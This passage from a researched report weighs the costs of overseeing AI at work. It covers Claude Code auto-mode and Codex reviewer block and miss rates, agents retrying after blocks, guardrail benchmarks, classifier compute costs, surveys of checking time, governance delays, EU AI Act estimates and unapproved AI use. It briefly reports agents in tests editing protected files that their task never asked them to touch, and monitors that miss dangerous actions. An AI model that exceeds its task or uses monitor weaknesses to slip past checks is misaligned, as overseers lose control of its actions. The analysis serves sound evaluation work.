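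If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions manually. In March, unattended runs ended at that point. Anthropic's current documentation says that the agent now keeps working in those runs, though the blocked action still doesn't run. An overnight job can therefore continue after repeated false blocks, but the agent may spend the night unable to complete a step it needs.

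In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox accounts for most exemptions from automatic review, leaving the reviewer only 720 of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's sample. OpenAI's user guide *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox if too many mundane actions need review, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 dangerous actions that an agent had actually attempted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

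| Classifier | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

A developer whose agent sends 500 harmless actions to the classifier would see about 43 blocks with the filter alone and about two with both stages. The filter alone would make auto mode almost unusable, because a session would reach the 20-block limit after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

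The second stage also lets through more of the dangerous actions. If one in 1,000 checked actions were dangerous (an invented figure), the second stage would prevent about 810 false blocks per 10,000 actions and let through one additional dangerous action. That trade is worthwhile if the action would have deleted a scratch file, but not if it would have deleted a customer database.

The 17% miss rate is also imprecise, because nine misses in 52 cases are consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

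These figures describe the classifier in March, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. In August, Anthropic reported that changes to the classifier had cut its miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%, but gave no new rate of false blocks. A classifier can miss fewer attacks by blocking more, so the changes may also have caused more false blocks.

### Harm in flagged sessions

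The classifier caught 89% of the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment, but the evidence from ordinary work is harder to interpret. Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, where 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level tested.

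The flagging rates are unknown, and the sample covers only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. The Gusto engineer, for example, verifies each action on live infrastructure by hand, and Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes there. Such sessions have more opportunity to damage a live system, so manual approval could look worse even if it were the better control. This difference in risk is a weaker explanation for the gap at low severity.

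### How often a job meets a false block

A low rate of false blocks per action can still affect many jobs. At 0.4%, a job with 25 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Vorwerck reports that roughly 10% of Gusto's session transcripts contained a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work". If Gusto's sessions averaged about 25 checked actions, false blocks alone could explain that 10%. To find out how many blocks were false, Gusto would need someone to judge a sample of them, as hospital pharmacists did with overridden alerts.

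In the best outside test, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (*Tether*, 2026) replayed 1,590 harmless runs of coding agents. Auto mode, using Sonnet 5, blocked something in 155 of them (9.7%). The rate was 35.3% on a set of system administration tasks and 5.7% on a larger set of software engineering tasks. Most of these blocks stopped file edits that the task description had explicitly allowed.

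When Sistla and colleagues gave the classifier their security policy and the permissions for each task, the overall rate fell to 3.5%, but the share of attacks it caught also fell, from 91.6% to 89.2%. A company that wanted the same reduction would have to pay someone to write such a policy. The one Sistla and colleagues used had 24 rules and many exceptions.

Sistla and colleagues compared auto mode with their own monitor, which stopped 74 of the harmless runs (4.7%). In 50 of those, the agent had edited a protected file that the task hadn't asked it to touch. A security team might want such edits blocked, so the rate of false blocks depends partly on who labels them.

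*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested approval systems on 102 harmless tasks. Each was paired with a dangerous task that had the same request and command and differed only in the code the command would run. Auto mode, using one of OpenAI's models as its classifier, blocked 3.9% of the harmless tasks. Because of that substitution, the result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic sells. Four other systems blocked between 0% and 15.7% of the harmless tasks, and the one at 0% also blocked none of the dangerous tasks.

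Wu and colleagues then varied the information given to their own approver. With only the conversation and the command, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. When it was also given the changes the command had made in an isolated copy of the project, it blocked 1.0%. This result and the effect of Sistla and colleagues' policy suggest that many false blocks result from missing information. If so, a company can reduce them by giving the monitor more information, without instructing it to be less strict.

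### What a false block costs

Anthropic argues that a false block usually causes just one retry, because the agent reconsiders and finds another approach. OpenAI's sample partly supports this. Its reviewer refused seven of the 720 actions it examined, and the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The user therefore faced three interruptions, compared with 720 under manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues also found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. Some of the other 0.9% were correct blocks, since users approve some actions that they should refuse.

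Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a different system, in which a small model approved 90% of actions and messaged a person on Slack about the rest. At that rate, someone would have had to answer 72 messages for OpenAI's 720 actions. A false alarm in that system takes a person's attention and leaves the agent waiting, so B is much larger than when the agent just tries something else.

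Retries don't always succeed, however. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports an experiment with simulated customer-service tasks, in which software blocked any action that broke the written rules. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the software, 68.9% when it blocked actions without explanation, and 70.9% when it gave a reason. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% could be due to chance. Many of the blocks were justified, so false blocks don't account for the whole loss. Explaining the blocks adds very little overhead and seems to recover about half of that loss.

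*AgentGuard* (2026) found that a set of 15 guardrails raised a coding agent's average cost per task by 2.5%, from 15.8 to 16.2 cents, and its number of actions by 4.1%. Reviewers judged that the guardrails had made 129 runs safer. But in 55 runs the agent left some harmless work undone, and in 26 of those runs safety did not improve. An agent that stops early also uses fewer tokens, so a company that looked only at its computing bill could miss that some of the savings came from unfinished work.

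The productivity loss grows with the rate of false alarms. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a test with simulated household robots in which an unguarded agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks. The agent completed 59.2% with a guardrail that raised false alarms on 2.7% of safe tasks, and 45.2% with one that raised them on 26.8%.

### Delay before an action runs

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published when the feature launched, acknowledged that the checks might slightly increase delay. OpenAI says it tracks the delay its reviewer adds, but neither company gives a figure.

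Independent measurements of the delay range from about two milliseconds to several seconds. The tool in *AgentTrust* (2026), which applies fixed rules, took a median of 1.7 milliseconds, while a general-purpose AI model asked to judge the same actions took 1.35 seconds. Wu and colleagues' approver took a median of 3.2 seconds, plus about half a second to run each allowed command in isolation. A reasoning check in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) took 3.6 seconds and used about 2,100 input tokens and 90 output tokens.

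At 3.2 seconds each, 500 checks would add about 27 minutes to an agent's work. The delay hardly matters when the agent runs overnight, but a developer waiting for the result loses that time. Manually approving 500 requests would take more than two hours, at the 16 seconds per request that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed with the shortest description.

A fast first stage avoids most of the delay. In *RealGuard* (2026), a mid-sized guard model took 50 milliseconds to give a verdict and another 224 to generate a written explanation. If every check included the explanation, the average would be 274 milliseconds. Anthropic's filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions. If only that share of checks included an explanation, the average would be 69 milliseconds.

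The second stage must also be good at recognising false alarms. Anthropic's second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that its filter had flagged. The reasoning check in the *Least-Privilege Auditing* experiment cleared only 23 of 73 such actions, so most of the extra time it spent on harmless actions didn't prevent a false block.

Choosing a monitor for speed or convenience can make false blocks much more common. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a commercial system that had to check each message within 100 milliseconds. Some smaller models caught more bad requests on individual tests, but they blocked too many harmless ones to be suitable. In an extreme case, NeMo Guardrails, software designed to moderate chatbots, blocked 96.2% of safe actions when *AgentTrust* applied it to agents. It treated routine steps, such as checking a project's status, as unsafe. The comparison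 served to promote a rival tool, so it probably doesn't show NeMo at its best, but a company that reused its chatbot filter for agents could have the same problem.

### Computing costs

The most detailed figures on computing cost come from classifiers that Anthropic uses for a different purpose, screening conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reported that screening inputs and outputs added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of refused queries by 0.38 percentage points.

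Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs. The table sets the computing cost of the previous generation at 100.

| Design | Computing cost | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
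| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Reading both sides of the conversation together made the system harder to fool but raised its computing cost by half. The third design cut that cost by a factor of 5.4. A newer classifier and more efficient software reduced it about threefold, and using two stages provided the rest of the reduction. The small classifier was a third the size of the larger one, but it accounted for 77% of the remaining cost because it read all the traffic and the larger one read only about 10%.

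To reduce computing further, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal numbers that Claude already produces while it writes an answer. The probe needs almost no extra computing, and it sent about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total at roughly 1% of computing for one of the company's models. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

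Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured against the 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the fall is only about a third. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so the true rate of false blocks could be below 0.05%. At 0.05%, a company that sends 10,000 queries a day would see about five refusals. A monitor for leaked customer data or unauthorised payments would probably interfere more often, because ordinary office work involves both customer data and payments.

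A company can't assume every monitor will cost 1%. *Exstill* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that it monitors all external use of its Astra model for signs of misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), and that this has a "significant compute cost". A probe also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies renting a model from OpenAI or Anthropic don't have.

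Even without a probe, the computing may be cheap compared with human review. Wu and colleagues report an API cost of about two cents per task. If an engineer costs $60 an hour (an invented figure), that pays for just over a second of their time.

### Who pays for the classifier

Since 7 August 2026, Anthropic hasn't charged Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier's tokens. Enterprise customers and customers using Claude through its API or a cloud provider continued to pay at first. Anthropic has since been moving the checks to its own servers, where they run as part of the agent's normal requests, so there are no separate classifier calls to bill. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, says the charge for these customers ended on 19 September.

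Some companies may still pay for the computing that monitoring uses. Many route their AI traffic through a gateway, a program that logs or filters it on the way to the provider. If the gateway drops the request for a server-side check, Claude Code makes its own classifier calls, which count towards the company's bill. For everyone else, Anthropic now bears the computing cost, which it may recover through its prices. Those companies' invoices don't list the cost of monitoring, and no invoice includes the time that developers lose to delays and false blocks.

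## Surveys of time spent checking and clearing governance

Several companies have instead asked workers and managers to estimate the time oversight takes. Surveys can cover work that leaves no useful logs, such as finance and human resources, and projects that were never approved to start. But the answers depend on memory and on how people understood the question, and most of the sponsors sell a product that they say reduces that time.

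### Workday's 37%

Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, reports in *Beyond Productivity* that fixing AI output uses up about 37% of the time that AI saves. Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 people for the report in November 2025. Half were directors or more senior, and half were managers or below. All worked full time at organisations with at least $100 million in revenue and used AI or encountered it in their daily work.

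Workday's 37% figure divides the time respondents estimated they spent "clarifying, correcting, or rewriting low-quality AI outputs received from others" by the time they estimated AI saved them personally. If an employee saves five hours a week with AI, spends one hour checking their own AI drafts and spends two hours repairing a colleague's, Workday's formula gives a loss of 40%, because it counts the two hours of repair and ignores the hour of checking. The 37% therefore estimates rework on other people's AI output. It can't show how much time oversight takes, although Financial Planning's *37% of AI time savings eroded by need to review and revise* presents it as a measure of oversight time.

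The time lost is also fairly small. Workday says highly engaged employees lose 1.5 weeks a year to fixing AI output, or a little over an hour a week. It also says only 14% of employees consistently get net-positive outcomes from AI, which is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 37%. The 14% may refer to people with high savings and little fixing. Someone who saved seven hours and spent three on fixes would then fall outside that group but still save four hours overall.

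Workday reports one finding about checking in two ways. It says in one place that 77% of the heavy users who do the most fixing check AI output more rigorously than human work, and in another that 77% check it with "the same or more rigor". The second wording includes people who check an AI draft exactly as they would check a colleague's, which adds little to the incremental cost of oversight.

Workday's *Companies Are Leaving AI Gains on the Table* (2026), which announced the survey, recommends "reinvesting in people" as the fastest way to reduce rework. The employees who gained most from AI reported more training. But they were concentrated in IT and marketing, while those who did the most rework were concentrated in human resources, where Workday says "good enough" output is rarely acceptable. The survey therefore can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the job.

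A September 2025 survey by the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab asked 1,150 US employees about receiving "workslop" from others, meaning AI content that looks like good work but does little to advance the task. According to Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, 40% had received it in the previous month. They estimated that each instance took them nearly two hours to deal with, Financial Planning reports.

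The two-hour figure also relies on recipients' memory, and it measures the time they spend when the sender hasn't checked properly. If a ten-minute check of each document by the sender would prevent those two hours of work, checking saves time overall as long as more than one document in 12 is bad.

### Thirteen hours a week in finance

The most widely reported estimate of checking time comes from a February 2026 survey by the research firm IDC for Sage, which sells accounting software. IDC questioned 2,275 senior finance decision-makers at companies with 20 to 1,999 employees. *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function* (Permenter and Bindels, 2026), IDC's brief on the results, reports that respondents spent an average of 12.9 hours a week on checking.

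IDC asked about time spent "checking, validating, or reconfirming outputs generated by AI or automated systems". Automated systems could include software that finance teams used long before current AI, such as a program that matches payments to invoices. This probably affected the answers a lot, because 62% of the organisations still ran their finance operations manually or with fixed rules, according to Sage's Canadian press release, *Finance Leaders say AI ROI is being eroded by trust gaps* (2026).

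Permenter and Bindels also warn that the reported hours may reflect "either individual or collective oversight effort". Sage's American release, *Finance Leaders Demand AI Transparency as 71% Reject Unexplained Decisions* (2026), omits this warning and reports that finance professionals spend nearly 13 hours a week on AI outputs. If ten people in a department shared those hours, each would spend about 1.3 hours a week.

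The average is also a poor guide to the typical respondent. Sage reports that 48% spend at least 15 hours a week on checking, including 19% who spend at least 30. Even if everyone in those groups spent only the minimum, they would contribute about 10 hours of the 12.9-hour average, so the other 52% could average no more than about five and a half hours each. Many of the highest answers may describe whole teams, because it is hard to believe that almost a fifth of senior finance staff personally spend at least 30 hours a week checking AI.

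IDC also asked what share of the time saved with AI went on reconstructing how it had produced its outputs, such as by tracing the source data or working out the assumptions. The average was about 26%. Others have since given this number different meanings:

- Sage's Canadian release says that 26% of finance leaders report that explaining AI outputs consumes productivity gains.
- Accounting Today says that 26% of respondents lose more than a quarter of the expected gains.
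- *The emerging economics of AI in finance*, Sage's web page promoting the research, says that verification, explanation and reconstruction together take 26% of the time saved.

IDC's brief supports none of these versions. The one on the web page also seems implausible, because if the 12.9 hours of checking were 26% of the time saved, AI would be saving each finance leader about 50 hours a week.

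Sage and Accounting Today also report a figure of 22% that isn't in the brief. Accounting Today describes it as the share of respondents who lose more than half of their expected gains to explaining outputs. Sage's release describes the lost time as "verification activity" and seems to limit the figure to the organisations with the worst losses. Accounting Today's reading is simpler and fits the overall average loss of 26%, since the other 78% of respondents could lose up to about 19% on average.

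The interviews that accompanied the survey give more detail than the survey itself on why checking takes time. Finance leaders described scripts that worked for one part of the company but not for others, outputs that drew on the wrong data, and results that looked plausible until an expert examined them. They rarely described dramatic failures. Teams had responded by building templates that link each figure to its source and reports that list exceptions. It is believable that AI creates this extra work, but IDC didn't measure how long the work takes or how long the same people used to spend reviewing their staff's work.

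### Whether "time saved" already includes checking

Someone who says that AI saves them four hours a week may already have subtracted the time they spend checking its output. If so, a researcher who subtracts checking time will count it twice.

This could reverse the result of a survey by Foxit, which sells document software. Accounting Today reports that executives said AI saved them 4.6 hours a week but that they spent 4 hours 20 minutes checking its output. Ordinary users said they saved 3.6 hours and spent 3 hours 50 minutes checking.

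| Group | Net gain if the saving leaves out checking | Net gain if the saving already includes checking |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | 16 minutes | 4 h 36 min |
| Ordinary users | −14 minutes | 3 h 36 min |

Foxit's conclusion that AI saves almost no time depends on the first interpretation. Respondents probably understood the question in different ways, so the true average could be anywhere between the two columns.

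Insightsoftware, which sells reporting software to finance teams, asked more directly in a poll whether checking AI output created extra work. According to Accounting Today, 20% of respondents said it frequently did, and 63% said it sometimes did. Most also reported saving one to five hours a week. These answers suggest that extra checking is common, but they don't show how much time it takes, since "sometimes" could mean five minutes a month or an hour every day.

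Relying on memory adds another error to the surveys. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and people may be no better at estimating how long they spent checking. Hospital logs recorded seconds of extra reading time for an AI-drafted reply to a patient. The logs show how much measured time can differ from recalled time, but they don't refute the surveys, because a finance forecast takes longer to check than a reply to a patient.

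The sponsors' recommendations tend to match what they sell. Sage recommends AI that can show its reasoning, and advertises its own as doing so. Zapier (2026) surveyed 1,100 US workers about cleaning up AI mistakes, then advised companies to invest in "orchestration platforms", a product it sells that connects AI tools into managed workflows. A sponsor can get a useful result without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions and decides which answers to publicise.

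### How much AI work people approve

Other surveys measure how much companies oversee AI rather than how long oversight takes. In July 2026, the polling firm Centiment surveyed 518 US executives for Zapier, all at companies with at least 100 employees and a written AI policy. Gillespie (2026) reports in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* that 26% said people at their company approve every AI action that is feasible to review manually. Another 29% said people approve most actions, 30% said people step in only for high-stakes ones, and 15% said AI works without any human approval.

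A company could choose the strictest answer and still let an AI system update 50,000 customer records a night without review, because that many changes aren't "feasible to review." At most 26% of these companies, therefore, have people approve everything. Zapier excluded companies without an AI policy, which probably review less.

Gillespie also writes that companies that approve every feasible action "aren't getting better output" than those that step in only for high-stakes work, but the article gives no data on output quality.

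Of the executives, 38% said that using AI without human review had already harmed their company. Among these, 49% thought their workplace had too much oversight of AI, compared with 9% of executives whose companies had no problems. Gillespie suggests that heavy oversight may cause failures by encouraging rubber-stamping, or that companies that watch closely may notice more failures. Companies may also have added controls after something went wrong, and their executives now find those controls excessive. Together, these figures imply that only about a quarter of all the executives thought there was too much oversight.

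### Waiting for permission to deploy

Many companies also require approval before anyone can use a new AI tool. An employee may have to describe the tool, document what data it uses, and wait for legal, security and privacy staff or a committee to decide. This process can delay all of the tool's benefits, but it happens only once for each use case, so it doesn't slow every output the way a permission prompt does.

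Credo AI, which sells software for managing these reviews, surveyed 371 senior leaders for *The State of AI Governance* (2026). *The Hidden Tax of Manual AI Governance* (Sanders, 2026), a Credo AI article about the findings, reports that 45% of organisations lose 11 to 20 hours a week to manual governance work. Among organisations with at least 100,000 employees, 27% lose at least 21 hours a week.

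Sanders calls this "a full-time job", which is about right for 40 hours, but one full-time job is a tiny expense for a company with 100,000 employees. Sanders also argues that the time spent on governance grows faster than the use of AI, because the share of organisations spending at least 21 hours a week on it rises from 5% to 23% when AI spreads from one or two departments to several. But those organisations presumably review many more proposals. If a company had ten times as many proposals and spent four times as many hours on them, each review would take less time.

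Companies probably lose more hours waiting for approval than they spend on the review itself. Credo AI found that 52% of low-risk uses clear review within a week, while 30% of high-risk uses take more than a month. The team in the earlier example, which writes 20 reports a week, saved 16 hours a week with AI after subtracting time spent on oversight. It would lose about 70 hours of savings during a one-month wait for approval. If five people each spent two hours on the review (an invented figure), the review would take only 10 hours of work.

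A company loses that much from the delay only if the tool works and is eventually approved. Some reviews stop tools that would have leaked data or wasted money. Credo AI's figures don't show how often that happens, or how much of the month reviewers spent on the proposal.

For Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*, NewtonX surveyed 100 leaders and 100 practitioners in early 2026, all at companies with at least 1,000 employees. The practitioners were managers and senior technical staff who build AI systems, oversee teams that do, or enforce the rules on them. Asked how many hours a month governance delays add to their work, 67% said nine or more, 33% said 17 or more and 16% said 33 or more.

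These answers imply an average of at least 11 hours a month, or about two and a half hours a week. That is plausible for people whose jobs involve getting AI systems approved, but far too high for ordinary employees. "Hours added by delays" could mean extra work or time spent waiting. An engineer who waits two days for approval while working on something else has lost much less than 16 hours. The 67% also has a margin of error of about nine percentage points because the survey covered only 100 practitioners.

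When asked what causes the most day-to-day friction, 36% of the practitioners chose waiting for reviews, approvals or escalations, more than chose any other answer. Among the leaders, 93% said that governance constraints stop AI projects from reaching production at least occasionally. This is some evidence of lost use that timestamps don't record, but "occasionally" could mean one project in a hundred, and some of those projects may have been stopped for good reason.

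Leaders and practitioners described different reactions to delay. Leaders most often said that teams wait for approval (44%). Among practitioners, 45% said they put exceptions or temporary controls in place, 31% reduced the project's scope, 19% paused work and 5% carried on with the risk unresolved. Zapier interprets the exceptions as a sign that people are working around governance. Some may be, but using a temporary control that a manager has agreed to does not bypass governance.

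Zapier's May 2026 survey of 548 US executives gives a much worse impression. In it, 52% said that employees working around AI governance policies was widespread, and another 27% said that specific teams did it (Kutch, 2026, *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies*). The executives were estimating other people's behaviour, while the practitioners described their own and had reason to present it favourably. Neither survey establishes how many employees break the rules, but the executives' answers suggest that executives at many companies suspect people of avoiding slow approvals.

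In the NewtonX survey, 59% of leaders said their organisation spends at least $1 million a year on AI governance, including staff, software and outside services. A $1 million budget would be $1,000 per employee at a company with 1,000 employees, the smallest size in the sample, and $20 per employee at one with 50,000. Zapier doesn't break the figures down by company size, and much of the money may pay for things other than review, so readers can't calculate the cost of a single approval from them.

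### The official forecasts for the EU AI Act

The European Commission forecast the cost per system in its impact assessment for the proposed AI Act in 2021. The forecast used figures from the Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop.

| Requirement | Estimated cost per system | Who pays |
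|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Supplier |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 | Supplier |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Supplier |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Supplier |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Company using the system |

All five add up to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. DataGuidance used that percentage in its headline, *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. The Commission estimated only €6,000 to €7,000, which it described as roughly 4–5%. It left out robustness because suppliers have to make their products work anyway, and human oversight because the customer pays for it. It then cut the rest by about a third to account for what suppliers would do without the law.

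The total reasonably leaves out work that companies would do anyway, as incremental oversight cost does, but it also leaves out human oversight, which makes it much less useful to a company that buys AI. The Commission put the cost of human oversight at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each system, so within about a year it could exceed everything the supplier spent on the other requirements. If a supplier sold one system to 100 companies and each needed its own overseer, the companies would together pay at least €500,000 a year. The Commission's forecast for the whole EU, €100 million to €500 million by 2025, also excludes this cost.

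The estimate for human oversight is also the least certain of the five. According to the study, the requirement doesn't fit its standard cost tables because nobody knew what kind of oversight regulators would accept. The estimate assumes that a company would need software upgrades, staff training and a tenth of an experienced data scientist's time. That time comes to 200 hours a year, or about four hours a week, and costs €6,400 at the study's rate of €32 an hour.

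Four hours a week might be enough to watch for faults and examine a sample of decisions, but not to review every decision in a busy system. Spread over five days, it would give a recruiter who screens 60 applicants a day about 48 seconds for each. Most experts at a workshop on the study thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. At twice that rate, the staff time alone would cost €12,800 a year.

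Proving that oversight exists costs extra. The study estimated that an outside assessment of one system would cost €23,000. About €3,400 of this was for human oversight, covering 30 hours of paperwork and six hours of the assessor's time. The paperwork estimate was based on the time it takes to document a laptop, which may be a poor guide to the time an AI system needs. The Commission expected most high-risk systems to need only internal checks, so most suppliers would avoid the assessor's fee.

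Critics put the total far higher. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, but the Commission rejected that figure, according to Tech Monitor. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) explains that the think tank had included the cost of setting up a quality management system, a formal set of procedures for controlling how a company develops and tests its products. Commission staff said that most companies making AI already had one. Both sides could be right about different companies, since a medical device manufacturer would pay little extra, while a new software company might have to build the whole system.

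The Act's high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so companies can't yet compare these forecasts with the cost of complying. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports that human oversight was a recurring concern in its interviews and analysis, but 15 interviews are too few to establish a typical cost. Companies preparing for the Act could start logging the hours they spend overseeing each system to check whether four hours a week is realistic.

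## Adoption and unapproved use under company controls

A log of oversight hours won't include employees who avoid the approved AI tool, whether they do the work by hand or paste the document into a chatbot on a personal phone. Controls could cause either behavior, but so could other things, such as an employer never having supplied an AI tool.

### Employer rules and AI use

The best evidence on how employers affect AI use comes from Denmark, where the national statistics office can send a survey to every resident's digital mailbox. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) surveyed 18,000 workers between November 2023 and January 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Many said that ChatGPT could halve the time a task took them but that they didn't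 intend to use it. Of these, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9% said they feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology.

Humlum and Vestergaard also gave a randomly chosen group of workers expert estimates of the time ChatGPT could save. Those workers changed their beliefs about ChatGPT, but over the next two weeks they used it no more than the other workers did. Something other than ignorance of the benefits was holding them back, and employer restrictions are a plausible part of the explanation.

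Outright bans were rare a year later. A second survey, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. About 6% said their employer prohibited chatbots, 21% said it allowed them and 43% said it encouraged them. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) used this survey to compare workers of similar age and experience in the same occupation.

| What the employer did | Workers who had used an AI chatbot at work |
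|---|---|
| None of the following | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Encouraging staff to use AI costs an employer almost nothing, yet it was associated with a larger difference in use than providing a company chatbot. Humlum and Vestergaard call the comparison descriptive because employers may be more likely to encourage AI where staff are already keen on it. The pattern held when they adjusted for the firm's age, size and productivity, and when they used coworkers' reports of the employer's policy.

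The table shows the effect of employer support but little about the effect of controls. Its first row combines employers that ban chatbots, employers that allow them and employers with no rule. An employer that encourages AI can also require a second person to review every output. The 35-point gap between the first row and the encouraged workers is therefore not an estimate of how much use companies lose to oversight.

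Users reported smaller benefits where their employer provided training or a chatbot but did not encourage its use. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that these employers may have wanted mainly to prevent misuse. Alternatively, a company chatbot or course might draw in people who have less to gain from AI, which would lower the average benefit even if nobody's work became harder.

When a control discourages people from using an AI tool, the loss depends on how much time the tool saves. An earlier version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. If a control discouraged ten such users from using a chatbot, the company would lose about ten hours a week. Tools in late 2026 can do much more, so the loss today is probably larger.

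### Reports of workers avoiding AI

In April 2026, Fortune reported that 80% of white-collar workers "outright refuse" to adopt AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*). The article relies on a WalkMe survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. WalkMe sells software that guides employees through other software. In the previous 30 days, 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools and done the work manually. Another 33% hadn't used AI at all.

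Neither group necessarily refused to use AI. The 54% would include someone who used AI 50 times in a month and once wrote an email by hand because it was quicker. WalkMe says that the non-users weren't resisting AI and that their employers hadn't reached them. The non-users reported the least training and support.

Lichtenberg attributes the avoidance to fear of what happens when AI works too well. Non-users reported the most anxiety about disruption, but that doesn't establish that anxiety kept them from using AI. Few of the Danish workers gave such fears as a reason, although they answered more than two years earlier, before AI-related layoffs were regularly in the news. None of WalkMe's figures in the article measures how many people avoided AI because of a control. The freelancer experiment is better evidence that oversight can reduce use, because participants relied less on AI when an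 evaluator could see their choices.

### Why estimates of shadow AI differ so much

1Password's 2025 survey found that 27% of employees used unapproved AI, while Lenovo's 2026 survey found up to a third and BlackFog (2026) found 49%. Microsoft and LinkedIn reported in 2024 that 78% of AI users were bringing their own AI tools to work, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI agents on company computers.

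Part of the difference arises because the percentages are shares of different groups. Microsoft and LinkedIn's 78% is a share of AI users, who were 75% of the knowledge workers surveyed, so it equals about 59% of all those surveyed. Bringing a tool to work also isn't always against the rules. In Denmark, 39% of the employers that encouraged chatbot use had no company version, so their staff had to find their own.

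BlackFog surveyed 2,000 employees of British and American companies with more than 500 staff. It found that 86% used AI for work at least weekly, which is unusually high. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people around the world, which *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites, 58% of employees used AI regularly. If the same proportion of those AI users used unapproved tools as in BlackFog's survey, about 33% of all employees would be using them. That is close to Lenovo's figure, so much of the gap between BlackFog's and Lenovo's results could come from how many respondents used AI.

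The same worldwide survey found that 44% had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. People can do this without using an unapproved tool, for example by putting customer records into an approved one. BlackFog found that 34% used free versions of tools that their company had approved, which could reasonably count as either approved or unapproved use.

Verizon's 2026 breach report and its press release describe the same figure differently. The report says that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not", as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). The press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the 45% as use of unapproved "shadow AI". The report also says that 67% of users reach AI services on company devices through non-company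 accounts. If that applies to the 45%, about 30% of employees are regular AI users with a non-company account.

Many employees can't accurately answer questions about unapproved tools because they don't know the rules. In WalkMe's survey, 34% of workers didn't know which tools their employer had approved. Half of Danish employees have no clear expectations for how they should use AI, according to Ipsos' *The uneven transition* (2026).

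The sponsors also have a commercial interest in the results. 1Password and BlackFog sell security software, and Lenovo sells computers and IT services. But 1Password had as much reason as BlackFog to publish a high figure, and it published the lowest, so commercial interest can't explain the whole range. A reasonable guess is that about a third of employees at large companies use unapproved AI tools. That includes people who once asked a public chatbot for a synonym and people who upload client files every day.

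### Network records of personal accounts

Companies can also measure unapproved use from network traffic. Netskope, which sells software to monitor and filter such traffic, reports in its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* that the share of AI users using personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year. The share using employer-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%, and the share using both rose from 4% to 9%.

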